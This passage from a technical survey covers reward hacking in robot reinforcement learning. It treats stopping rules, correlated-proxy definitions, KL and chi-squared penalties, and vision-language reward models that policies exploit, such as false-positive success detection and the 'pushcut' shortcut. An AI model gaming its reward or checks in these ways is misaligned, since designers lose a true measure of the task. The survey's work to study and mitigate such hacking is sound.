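The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues does not require access to the true reward, only an upper limit θ on its angle to the proxy. At each stage, one divides the next gain in proxy reward by the distance the visit frequencies have to move. Training stops when this slope falls below sin θ times the slope the proxy would have without any edges. In the cup example, the angle between proxy B and the true reward is 60 degrees, and sin 60° is about 0.87. The first stretch has the full slope and the second has half of it, so the rule stops training at the end of the first stretch, where the true reward is highest. (The paper's printed pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round. The theorem and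 its corollary have it right.)

The rule is based on the worst case for the true reward. If proxy B had been the true reward, stopping there would have lost 0.15. If the designers had wrongly assumed the angle was at most 25 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.42 of the full slope, and training would have continued to the rough policy.

Karwowski and colleagues tested an early-stopping rule on small grids, trees and randomly generated decision processes with up to 512 states. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, a figure that depends on how they sampled the rewards. Early stopping prevented every drop, but it meant missing an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment.

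The explanation probably applies to robots more easily than the rule does. For a policy that uses camera images, the list of visit frequencies is far too long to compute exactly, and estimates from trial runs are noisy and expensive. Designers also rarely know the angle, although Karwowski and colleagues note that an expensive measure of the true reward, such as expert judgement, could provide an estimate. Engineers with such a measure could also simply test the policy at intervals and keep the best version.

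### Correlation under the initial policy

Pan and colleagues found that the proxy and true rewards in their experiments were usually positively correlated, even when training on the proxy did harm. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) based a definition on this observation in *Correlated Proxies*. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward in the behaviour the designers have in mind. They therefore define a correlated proxy as one whose correlation r with the true reward is above zero over the states and actions that the initial policy visits.

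For the cup policy with 60% idle, 30% careful and 10% rough attempts, the correlation between proxy B and the true reward is about 0.75. Nearly all of that correlation comes from the idle attempts, which score 0 on both, so the proxy is good at separating trying from not trying. Once training has removed the idle attempts, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward across the remaining careful and rough attempts is −1.

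Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for a correlated proxy has a lower true reward than the initial policy. The rough policy does not qualify because its true reward of 0.5 is above the initial policy's 0.35, although the pair of rewards is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes Laidlaw and colleagues' definition as less strict.

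The result depends on the initial policy. If it is careful in 80% of attempts, rough in 10% and idle in 10%, its true reward is 0.85. The correlation is still positive, at about 0.35, but maximising proxy B now lowers the true reward from 0.85 to 0.5. Robot policies trained on good demonstrations resemble this second case more than the first, because their true reward is already high.

Laidlaw and colleagues checked their definition in Pan and colleagues' traffic, COVID and insulin environments, the tomato-watering grid and a language model. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the initial policy, but maximising the proxy left the true reward lower than at the start. The insulin task shows that which reward counts as "true" depends on the designers' aims. Pan and colleagues trained on health risk and treated cost as the true reward, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues made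 health the true reward and used a proxy that favoured cheaper treatment.

A learned reward is also only a correlated proxy, even when it is accurate on the initial policy's behaviour. Fluri and colleagues (2025) show that a low error in a learned reward does not guarantee a good policy. Suppose a success should score 1 and a failure 0, and a reward model scores every execution correctly except for one kind of failure, which it scores 1.5. If that failure makes up one in 1,000 of the initial policy's executions, the model's average error is only 0.0015, yet a policy that maximises its score fails every time. The average error can be made arbitrarily small by making the failure rarer in the initial policy's executions, but the policy that maximises the learned reward stays the same.

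Testing the reward model on more executions from the initial policy may not reveal the problem, because a test set of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing no example of this failure.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Engineers often try to keep training close to the behaviour on which they checked the reward. The usual tool is the KL penalty. Let p₀(τ) be the probability of an execution τ under the initial policy, p(τ) its probability under the new one, and r(τ) its total reward. For a fixed starting state and a predictable environment, training maximises

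Σ p(τ) r(τ) − β Σ p(τ) ln[p(τ)/p₀(τ)]

The second sum is the KL divergence of the new policy from the initial one. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise, and β sets the price of moving away. To find the best p, define another set of probabilities:

q(τ) = p₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes them add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(τ) = β ln[q(τ)/p₀(τ)] + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels p₀ and leaves

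β ln Z − β Σ p(τ) ln[p(τ)/q(τ)]

The first term does not depend on the new policy. The sum is the KL divergence of p from q, which is never negative and is zero only when p = q. The optimum is therefore p = q, so the new probability of an execution is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

If chance affects the outcome, a policy cannot reweight whole executions this way, because it controls only its actions. The same formula then applies to each action, with the reward replaced by the expected future reward minus future penalties.

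For the cup policy that starts with 60% idle attempts, the formula gives these results under proxy B:

| β | Idle | Careful | Rough | Proxy B | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 44% | 36% | 20% | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 38% | 34% | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 7% | 27% | 66% | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 2% | 98% | 0.99 | 0.51 |

As the penalty weakens, the true reward rises and then falls, as it did under steepest ascent. The best β is about 0.28, but engineers could not find it from the proxy alone, because the proxy keeps rising.

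The penalty protects against behaviour that the initial policy never or almost never produces. An execution with probability zero stays at zero. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no execution can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely, which is about 55 times for β = 0.25. An exploit that occurs once in a million attempts would then occur less than once in 18,000 attempts.

This protection weakens when the reward has no upper limit or β is small. In the earlier example, the misjudged failure scored 1.5 and a success scored 1. If half of the initial policy's executions are successes, they outnumber these failures by 500 to 1. At β = 0.25 the ratio falls to about 68 to 1, and at β = 0.05 these failures outnumber the successes by 44 to 1.

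The penalty does little against an exploit that the initial policy already uses. Suppose 50% of executions succeed and score 1, 10% are false positives that also score 1, and 40% are failures that score 0. At β = 0.5, successes rise to 76% and false positives to 15%. The ratio between them stays at five to one however weak the penalty is, because their scores are equal. The drawer policy of Luo and colleagues showed a similar pattern, with more successes and more wrong drawers. Researchers have since used the formula to predict which robot failures will grow. Engineers have to change the scores to reduce the share of false positives among high-scoring executions.

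### Penalising change in visited states

In the experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues, training with a KL penalty on actions sometimes failed to improve on the initial policy, even with the best β. One reason is that a small change in actions can greatly change the states a policy visits. Suppose a robot can turn left at the first of 100 steps, and the initial policy does so 1% of the time. The new policy turns left half the time and afterwards acts exactly like the initial one. Its KL penalty before multiplying by β is about 1.6, all from the first step, or 0.016 per step on average. Yet half of its runs go through states that the initial policy rarely visited. If the left branch gives an extra 0.05 of reward per step, the penalty applies only at the first step, but a run that turns left collects the extra reward on each of the 99 remaining steps.

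In the insulin task, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. A robot has the same problem because it may take hundreds of actions, each of which affects the next observation. The problem does not arise for a language model that writes a single reply, since the whole reply counts as one action.

Pan and colleagues found results consistent with this when they tried to detect harmful policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. A detector that used the average difference scored 89% at distinguishing harmful from acceptable policies in one traffic task (guessing scores 50%), but only 53% in the task with the blocked slip road and 45% in one COVID task. A detector that used the range of differences within a run scored 71% and 88% on those last two tasks. This suggests that a few large differences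 can matter more than the average, although the two tasks involved only 23 and 13 policies.

Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalise the difference in visit frequencies. They measure it by the χ² divergence, which sums μ²/μ₀ over all states and actions and subtracts 1, where μ is the new frequency and μ₀ the initial one, both scaled to add up to 1. Their theorem gives a guaranteed minimum for the change in true reward:

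(true gain)/σ ≥ (1/r) × [(proxy gain)/σ̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Here σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the initial policy. In the proof, once both rewards are on the same scale, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus a remainder, which has variance 1 − r² under the initial policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits how much a change in visit frequencies can inflate the remainder. The theorem requires the initial policy to have a nonzero chance of visiting every state-action pair that the new policy visits.

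The two cup policies show the effect of the correlation r. Moving from either initial policy to the always-rough policy raises proxy B by 2.24 standard deviations, with a χ² divergence of 9. For the weak initial policy, r is 0.75 and the subtracted term is 2.00, which is less than 2.24, so the theorem guarantees that the true reward improves. It rises by 0.15. For the good initial policy, r is 0.35 and the subtracted term is 2.81, which exceeds 2.24, so the theorem gives no guarantee, and the true reward falls by 0.35.

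The χ² divergence also penalises rare behaviour more heavily than the KL divergence does. If the new policy visits a state 1,000 times as often as the initial one did, each visit has a weight of about 7 (the natural logarithm of 1,000) in the KL divergence and about 1,000 in χ². Since nobody can compute visit frequencies directly in a large environment, Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' visits apart and estimate the ratio from its output.

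The table gives median true rewards over five training runs, with traffic and insulin in thousands. Higher is better.

| Environment | Initial policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
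| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Penalising visits to states and actions worked better than penalising actions in all four environments, but a χ² penalty on states alone reached only −2.18 in traffic, worse than the KL penalty on actions. The table reports each method at the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and designers without access to the true reward could not choose it this way.

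For a robot arm, the second network would have to compare visits using camera images and joint readings, and errors in its estimate could weaken the penalty. The correlation r is easier to obtain. Before starting reinforcement learning, engineers can run the initial policy, measure the intended outcome separately, and compare it with the proxy. They would need a strong penalty or a different proxy if the correlation is low, and could use a weaker penalty, but not drop it, if the correlation is high.

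## Rewards written by language models and scored by vision models, 2018–2026

On a real robot, a reward program cannot read a cup's position from memory as it can in a simulator, so engineers must measure the outcome with sensors. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists equipment that earlier projects used, including thermal cameras to track liquids, motion capture to track objects and accelerometers to track a door. Each new task needed new equipment, and the robot could train only where someone had installed it.

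Researchers therefore looked for rewards that need only a camera. Some trained small networks to recognise success in an image, and later projects used large pretrained models to score whole videos. Language models can also write the reward formula, but the formula usually still needs positions that a simulator supplies.

### Success classifiers and the images that fool them

A success classifier is a network that estimates the probability p that an image shows the finished task. Designers train it with images of the finished task as positive examples and other images as negatives. The robot's reward is log p, which is about −4.6 for p = 0.01, −0.7 for p = 0.5 and 0 for p = 1. Singh and colleagues note that this reward often rises smoothly as the robot approaches the goal, which helps the robot learn.

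The classifier is reliable only on images similar to its training examples. Suppose the negative examples come from an arm moving at random, so they all show a cup far from its coaster. An image of the gripper hiding the coaster would resemble none of the examples, and the classifier might give it a 0.9 probability of success. Because training raises the reward, the policy will tend to produce such images more often. To prevent this with a fixed set of examples, the designers would need negatives covering every situation the robot could reach.

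In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) proposed VICE, which collects negative examples during training. After each round, VICE adds the policy's latest images to the negatives and retrains the classifier, so an image that fooled the classifier in one round scores lower in the next. Images of real successes also join the negatives, but the designers' positive examples offset them. If equal numbers of similar images carry each label, the classifier gives them a probability of about 0.5. A misleading image has only negative labels, so its probability falls towards 0.

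In one simulated test, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal 3 metres away. It ended 2.7 metres from the goal on average with an ordinary classifier, whose negative examples came from random behaviour, and 0.6 metres away with VICE. In another test, an arm pushed a block to within 0.09 of its target with VICE and 0.25 with the ordinary classifier. The final distances alone do not show whether the policies earned high scores from the ordinary classifier without completing the tasks or received too little guidance from it.

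VICE needed many example images, including 10,000 for the pushing task. Singh and colleagues reduced this number by having the robot ask a person to label 25 to 75 images during each training run. The robot asked about the images that the classifier had rated most likely to show success since the last question. Asking about the images on which the classifier was least certain, a more common method, worked less well. The policy exploits false positives, which occur only among images that the classifier scores as successes. With Singh and colleagues' method, real robots learned to push a mug onto a coaster, put books on a shelf and drape cloth over an object, each in one to four hours.

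### Reward formulas by trial and error

Designers who train in simulators can still write rewards as formulas. They usually refine them by trial and error, training a policy, looking at the result and adjusting the reward. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this process in a small grid world where an agent has to find water before it can eat. They measured true performance by how much of the time the agent was not hungry. A reward that worked well with one learning algorithm and its settings could work poorly with another. Experts who designed rewards for the task also overfitted them to the algorithm they were using.

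The experts also tended to judge how good each situation was on its own, although training maximises the total reward over an episode. The same mistake appears in the reward for keeping the cup near the coaster, which encouraged the arm to hover.

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automated this trial and error. A language model, GPT-4, reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, then writes 16 reward programs. The system trains a policy with each program and scores each policy with a separate task metric written by people. It then returns the best program to GPT-4 with statistics from its training run, and GPT-4 writes another 16. After five rounds, the selected rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

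Because the system keeps the reward with the highest task score, any gap between that score and the designers' intention can cause reward hacking. Suppose the score counts a cup as placed if its centre ends up within 2 centimetres of the coaster's centre, even if the cup is lying on its side. Suppose also that each reward program has a 5% chance of producing a policy that tips cups onto the coaster and earns a higher task score than careful placement. With 80 independent programs, there is a 98% chance that at least one produces such a policy, and the system would select it. A person watching the arm would probably reject that reward.

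### Scoring a video against an instruction

A vision-language reward model takes video frames of the robot and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the coaster", and outputs either a judgement of success or a score for progress. The same model can in principle score many tasks, since designers only have to change the instruction. General-purpose vision-language models can score robot videos without further training, but several groups have trained them on such videos to make the scores more accurate.

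Most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations, so these videos are a poor source of failures. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created failures from successful videos by changing the instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows no success at "clean the pot on the stove" and partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf. They also cut videos off before the task was finished. Another vision-language model checked the resulting labels. They then added real successes and failures that people had scored, which brought the training set to 45,072 examples.

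RoboReward scores an episode from 1, for no relevant change, to 5, for a final state that meets every requirement. On 2,831 test examples that people had checked, its larger version had an average error of 0.665 points, compared with 0.691 for GPT-5 mini and 0.906 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model Google trained for robotics. The smaller version's average error rose from 0.845 to 1.450 without the manufactured failures.

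Lee and colleagues then used steering to improve a diffusion policy on a real robot arm. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Task | Initial policy | Human reward | RoboReward 8B | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy monkey on a towel | 5% | 75% | 50% | 10% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 90% | 80% | 45% |

The more accurate reward model produced the better policies, consistent with the team's simulations, where reward accuracy and policy success had a correlation of 0.83. However, a low average error in the reward does not guarantee a good policy. Average error also counts a failure scored two points too high the same as a success scored two points too low.

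### Comparing attempts, and picking up the wrong object

Progress is hard to label in a failed attempt. If a robot lifts a cup, drops it and picks it up again, people may disagree about how much progress it had made at each moment. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training on comparisons as well as scores. A failed attempt can then be labeled as worse than a successful one without being given a score.

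Their dataset has more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. In a successful demonstration, the progress label rises steadily from 0 to 1 with time. The comparisons come from three sources:

- a success and a failure at the same task;
- videos of two different tasks with the instruction for one of them, where the other video has a progress label of zero;
- a normal video and a version that runs partly backwards, to represent progress that the robot undoes.

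The resulting model, Robometer, outputs progress and success for each frame and can also pick the better of two videos. Liang and colleagues tested it on recordings from settings not in its training data. They measured how well its final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts, on a scale from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. Robometer scored 0.64 (0.66 in the paper's text), against 0.50 for the better version of RoboReward. When trained on progress alone, the model scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding recordings of failed attempts produced the rest of the gain.

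They also used both models to improve a policy on a real robot, again by steering. On a one-stage task, success rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, it rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward.

Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to RoboReward often giving the maximum score to unrelated behaviour, such as picking up an object the instruction did not name. Because the same scores determined when an episode ended, a wrong pick could earn full reward and stop the attempt before the robot corrected itself. RoboReward's training data include videos with mismatched instructions, but this evidently did not remove the error.

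The finding comes from the developers of a competing model, and each success rate is based on 20 trials. Lee and colleagues had also trained RoboReward to judge finished episodes, not to decide when to end one. But the wrong-object failures are consistent with the results of *CriticHack*, in which Luo and colleagues fine-tuned simulated policies against both reward models.

### Better policies from recorded attempts

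Learned scores can improve a policy without online reinforcement learning. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, trained a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, to estimate progress from images, using elapsed time in successful recordings as the label. For each of four real-world tasks, they recorded and scored 60 attempts by an existing policy. They then duplicated the best attempts, cut others off shortly after their highest score, discarded the worst and trained the policy to imitate what remained.

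| Task | Before | Scored by original Qwen3-VL | Scored by adapted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38.3% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43.3% | 31.7% | 55.0% |
| Open a drawer | 46.7% | 18.3% | 61.7% |
| Pull a tissue from its box | 8.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |

With the adapted model, success rates over 60 trials improved on every task. The original model made two of the policies worse, so even selecting from recordings requires reasonably accurate scores. But the policy never practised with the scores as its reward, so it could not search for new behaviour that scored well without completing the task. The gains are therefore better evidence that the model can rank existing attempts than that its scores would stay accurate throughout reinforcement learning.

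Wu and colleagues tested online training in simulation, where the adapted progress score raised success from 55.6% to 58.9%. Success was 60.7% with the simulator's own reward, 57.4% with Robometer and 53.4% with RoboReward. They trained only one policy with each reward, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

### The nut that never reached the peg

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of reward hacking in which a vision-language model supplied the reward. A simulated arm had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. At every step, Qwen3-VL received the video so far and gave a reward of 1 if it classified the task as complete and 0 otherwise. The predicted reward rose during training, but the arm never put the nut on the peg.

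The model often gave a reward for success too early, for example while the arm was still picking up the nut. Gumbsch and colleagues measured its errors on clips from three successful demonstrations. It rewarded 5.3% of the clips in which the task was unfinished and 0.6% of those in which it was complete, so an unfinished clip was about nine times as likely to be rewarded. These rewards therefore gave a policy little incentive to finish the task.

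Their repair, Demo2Reward, changes the instruction and leaves the reward model's weights alone. It needs only a few demonstrations, three for each simulated task and ten for a real one, with labels showing when the task is complete. The program cuts each demonstration into clips that start at the beginning and end at successive steps. A second vision-language model receives the current instruction, its error rates and some misjudged clips, and writes a new instruction. The program keeps the new version if it has a higher value of

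(share of unfinished clips scored 0) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips scored 1)

With this weighting, avoiding false positives on another 1% of the unfinished clips raises the score as much as recognising every finished clip. An instruction that recognises only 10% of finished clips but has no false positives scores 1.001, slightly higher than the 1.000 for one that recognises all finished clips but has false positives on 1% of unfinished clips.

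An instruction that never gives a reward also scores 1.000, and the search rarely recovers once it finds one. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore ran the search ten times, for 100 steps each time, and kept the best result. The table shows the effect on the demonstration clips for all four tasks whose error rates they report.

| Task | False positives before | False positives after | Successes recognised before | Successes recognised after |
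|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3% | 0% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Put a can in its place | 26.1% | 0% | 100% | 68.8% |
| Fit a square nut | 1.4% | 0% | 33.3% | 6.7% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% | 0% | 0% | 41.3% |

These figures come from the same clips the program used to tune the instructions, so new videos could produce more errors. The unfinished clips also came from successful demonstrations and contained no real failures, such as a dropped nut or a wrong object. Some tuned instructions depend on details of the scene. The one for pushing a mug under a coffee machine requires a small green dot near the spout. Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction could overfit to its demonstrations and stop working if the visual conditions change.

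The new instructions helped in policy training, which is a stronger test. Success rates rose by up to 40% on the simulated tasks, and on one task they came close to the rates from training on the true reward. A real arm trained to put a lid on a pot did about as well with Demo2Reward as with a hand-defined success test. After about 100 episodes, its success rate with Demo2Reward was 20% higher than with the original instruction.

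In these policy experiments, the reward model scored only the end of each episode, because scoring every step would have taken too much computation. Gumbsch and colleagues also made every episode run to its time limit. The simulators can stop an episode as soon as the task is complete, but they do so using the true state, which the learner is not supposed to have access to.

Ending an episode early when the task really succeeds could leak information about success, as an invented example shows. Suppose γ = 0.99, a real success ends the episode at step 40, and a false positive earns its reward at the 100-step limit. If both score 1, the discounted return is 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.67 for the real success and only 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37 for the false positive. Training would favour the real success even though the reward model scored both the same. Early ending would then make the reward model look better than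 it is, and the advantage would disappear on a real robot with no other way to detect success.

### The same attempt in different words

Demo2Reward works because the wording of an instruction affects the score. This sensitivity is a problem when two wordings mean the same thing. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) give the example of "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". A reward model scored the same video 1 with one wording and 5 with the other.

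Their benchmark, RoboRMBench, has 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 paraphrases. Some paraphrases replace individual words, some change the sentence structure, and others switch between describing the action and describing the desired result. Three language models checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning. In a sample of 210, the models caught 24 of the 25 changes in meaning that people had found.

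Jeung and colleagues counted how often a recording received a failing score of 1 or 2 with one paraphrase and a passing score of 4 or 5 with another. When the paraphrases switched between describing actions and describing results, this happened for 61% of recordings with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 16% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 9% and 11% with the two versions of RoboReward. Larger general-purpose models were not reliably better than smaller ones. The benchmark draws on RoboReward's test set, so its recordings resemble RoboReward's training data, which may favour those two models.

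A robot policy cannot rewrite its instruction, so this weakness differs from a visual trick that the policy can learn. If the wording stays fixed throughout training, the scores are consistent but may be consistently wrong. Engineers who test a reward model with one wording and train with another could miss the false positives that the second wording produces. Jeung and colleagues also had reward models choose the best of several recorded attempts. Among models with similar average errors, those with fewer self-contradictions chose better attempts.

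### When false positives cost more than false negatives

Suppose a detector gives a reward of 1 to real successes with probability t, and to one kind of failure with probability f. A policy that always succeeds has an average reward of t, and one that always fails in that way has an average of f. If the detector misses half of successes at random and never rewards a failure, t is 0.5 and f is 0. The best policy still succeeds, although learning takes longer. If f is 0.6 but t is still 0.5, failing in that way is rewarded more than succeeding.

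With training, a policy more often fails in ways that the success detector rewards, but the detector usually misses fewer of its successes. For example, if the detector misses successes when a cup's handle points left, the policy can learn to put the cup down with the handle pointing right, which still completes the task.

The square-nut task gives direct evidence that false positives can do more harm than missed successes. Demo2Reward cut the false-positive rate from 1.4% to zero, while the share of successes recognised fell from 33.3% to 6.7%. The policy trained with the new instruction still did better. Its training algorithm also learned from demonstrations, which probably made the missed successes less harmful.

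False negatives matter more when successes are rare. If the initial policy succeeds in 5% of attempts and the detector recognises every success, the robot receives a reward about once in 20 attempts. If the detector recognises only 6.7% of successes, the robot receives a reward about once in 300 attempts. With the original instruction for the stick-pulling task, the detector produced no false positives on the demonstrations, but it also recognised no successes, so it provided no reward to learn from.

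A related problem can occur even when a classifier makes few mistakes. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) points out that a classifier that easily separates images of a robot's early attempts from images of the finished task gives those attempts almost no reward. The researchers therefore made the classifier's outputs less sharp, so that partial progress would also raise the reward.

Missed successes can also be a problem when engineers select recordings for imitation. A policy that succeeds in 8.3% of attempts, the starting rate in the tissue task of Wu and colleagues, produces about five successes in 60 recordings. If a scorer misses four of them, the policy has only one success to imitate. Accepting failures is harmful too, since Liang and colleagues found that even small amounts of unsuitable data made imitation worse. The balance between the two errors depends on how many successes the engineers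 can do without.

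## Reinforcement learning on imitation-trained policies in physics simulators and world models, 2025–2026

In a physics simulator, a program can check success from the exact positions of the objects, so engineers do not need a camera-based detector, which can give false positives. In 2025 and 2026, several projects used this check to improve vision-language-action models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Other projects replaced the simulator with a world model, a learned network that predicts what the robot would see after its actions. These projects need a detector because a world model produces images instead of object positions. The policy can then exploit errors in both the predicted images and the detector.

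### The training loop

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, trained OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model built on a language model with seven billion parameters. It had already learned from demonstrations. Their program then repeated four steps:

1. It ran the policy several times from the same starting scene. The policy picked its actions at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differed.
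2. The simulator marked each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure.
3. The program compared each attempt with its group by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. Training made every action more probable if its attempt had a positive advantage, and less probable if its attempt had a negative one.

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.6 and each failure about −0.5 (using the sample standard deviation). If six succeed, the values are about 0.5 and −1.6. Successes change the policy most when they are rare. When all eight attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero, so the program discards the group and runs another.

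This method, GRPO, was developed for training language models. PPO, an older method, trains a second network to estimate the policy's expected return from its current situation, then compares the actual result with that estimate. The estimate changes during an attempt, so PPO can credit early and late actions differently, whereas *SimpleVLA-RL* gives every action in an attempt the same credit.

Both methods limit how far one round can change the policy. Once an action's probability has risen by a set percentage, raising it further no longer improves the training objective. Li and colleagues raised this limit from 20% to 28% and made the choice of actions more random so the policy would try more varied behaviour. They also removed the KL penalty. This saves memory, but the penalty no longer keeps the policy close to its demonstrations.

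### Gains over imitation

The table gives average success rates before and after reinforcement learning. LIBERO and RoboTwin are collections of simulated manipulation tasks.

| Test | Initial policy | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, 50 demonstrations per task | 91.0% | 99.1% |
| LIBERO, one demonstration per task | 48.9% | 96.9% |
| RoboTwin 1.0, four tasks | 39.8% | 70.4% |
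| RoboTwin 2.0, twelve tasks | 38.3% | 68.8% |
| Real robot arms, four tasks | 17.5% | 38.5% |

Reinforcement learning with one demonstration per task outperformed imitation learning with all 50 demonstrations. The policies tested on real robots had trained only in simulation, and each task had 50 trials. In one task, a bottle falls over unless the arm lines up correctly on the first attempt. The initial policy never lined up correctly, while the improved policy did in 14% of trials.

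Reinforcement learning also harmed other skills less than further imitation. Li and colleagues trained policies on nine of the ten tasks in a LIBERO suite and tested them on the tenth. Both methods exceeded 90% success on the trained tasks. Further imitation often reduced success on the held-out task to zero, while reinforcement learning improved it in every suite they tested, in one case from 43.3% to 71.8%.

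*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning, particularly PPO, generalized better than imitation learning to new meanings and disturbed execution. The two methods did about equally well with new appearances.

### What a success signal leaves open

A reward of 1 for success treats all successful attempts alike, regardless of the arm's route, how hard it presses, or whether it knocks over other objects. Suppose a policy for the cup task drags the cup across the table in half of its attempts and lifts it in the other half. If dragging succeeds 90% of the time and lifting 60%, the average success rate is 75%. Dragging is 15 percentage points above this average and lifting is 15 below, so training shifts the policy towards dragging.

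The reward also applies to the whole attempt. If the arm knocks over a salt cellar and then places the cup correctly, training makes every action in that attempt more likely, including the one that knocked it over. Other attempts can correct this only if knocking over the salt cellar makes success less likely.

One task in RoboTwin 2.0 is to move a can to a pot. In every demonstration, the robot grasps the can, carries it over and sets it down. Li and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning, the policy pushed the can across the table instead. It also pushed the object in a task that requires placing one object beside another. Li and colleagues called this behaviour "pushcut", for push-driven shortcut, and compared it to the moments of insight reported in language models.

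Pushcut can reasonably be called an invention rather than a reward hack. The instruction was to move the can, which doesn't require lifting it, and the can does end up at the pot. In the Lego case, the reward program registered the flipped brick as being in the gripper when it wasn't. Success on the can task rose from 28.1% to 61.2%, and a robot that pushes doesn't need a secure grasp. A separate reward for grasping would have discouraged this solution.

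Pushing the can instead of lifting it is arguably a shortcut, because the demonstrations contained information that the reward omitted. Lifting a can keeps it clear of other objects, and a person carrying an open can normally holds it upright. A pushed can may tip over or hit something. Pushing also depends on friction between the can and the table, which physics simulators only approximate. The real-robot trials did not include the pushing tasks, so they do not show whether the pushes would work on a real table.

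Pushing the can is a legitimate solution if the stated task specifies only the can's final position, but it may be reward hacking if the designers also want the can to stay upright throughout and everything else to stay in place. The success rate doesn't distinguish successes that involved a spill or a collision from clean ones. To count them, the designers could record the can's greatest tilt and the movement of every other object.

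The training objective may also have favored pushing, because it averages over the steps of each attempt and so gives each action in a short attempt more weight than one in a long attempt. If pushing takes fewer steps than grasping, carrying and releasing, each action in a successful push gets a larger increase in probability. This follows from the formula, but the effect on the can task may have been small.

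### What the demonstrations protect

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour that the policy tries, so starting from demonstrations protects against exploits that the policy never attempts. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, reinforcement learning failed completely when the initial policy never succeeded, and it brought negligible gains when the initial policy succeeded less than 5% of the time. The same limit probably prevents many elaborate exploits that require a long series of unlikely actions, such as the box surfing of the hide-and-seek agents.

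The protection weakens as training goes on because each round's limit applies only to the change from the previous round's policy. Without a KL penalty, nothing in the objective keeps the policy close to the initial one. If an action's probability starts at 1% and each round multiplies it by 1.28, it passes 50% after 16 rounds. Pushing may have become common this way, after clumsy grasps happened to nudge the can into place and earned a reward.

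The reward has to correct mistakes that the initial policy already makes, such as opening the wrong drawer. A success signal discourages these mistakes only when the attempt fails, so an arm that opens both the wrong drawer and the right one still earns the full reward.

Training in simulation can also make a policy worse at handling real images. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models* (2026) addresses this problem with a method called RL-Co. The policy first imitates a mix of real and simulated demonstrations. It then trains in simulation by reinforcement learning, while a second term in the objective keeps training it to reproduce the human actions in the real recordings. On four real tabletop tasks, RL-Co outperformed both fine-tuning on real data alone and imitating real and simulated data together. Reported real-world success rose by 24% with OpenVLA and 20%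 with π0.5.

The second term compares the policy's actions with people's actions in the recorded situations, whereas a KL penalty applies in the situations that arise during practice. If people in the recordings always set cups down gently, the term discourages the policy from slamming them down when its images come from a real camera. It has less influence in situations that the recordings do not cover. In principle, a policy could learn to slam cups in simulated images and place them gently in real ones. That would be harmless on the real robot, but the simulated success rate would then be a poor measure of real performance.

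### Predicted video as a simulator

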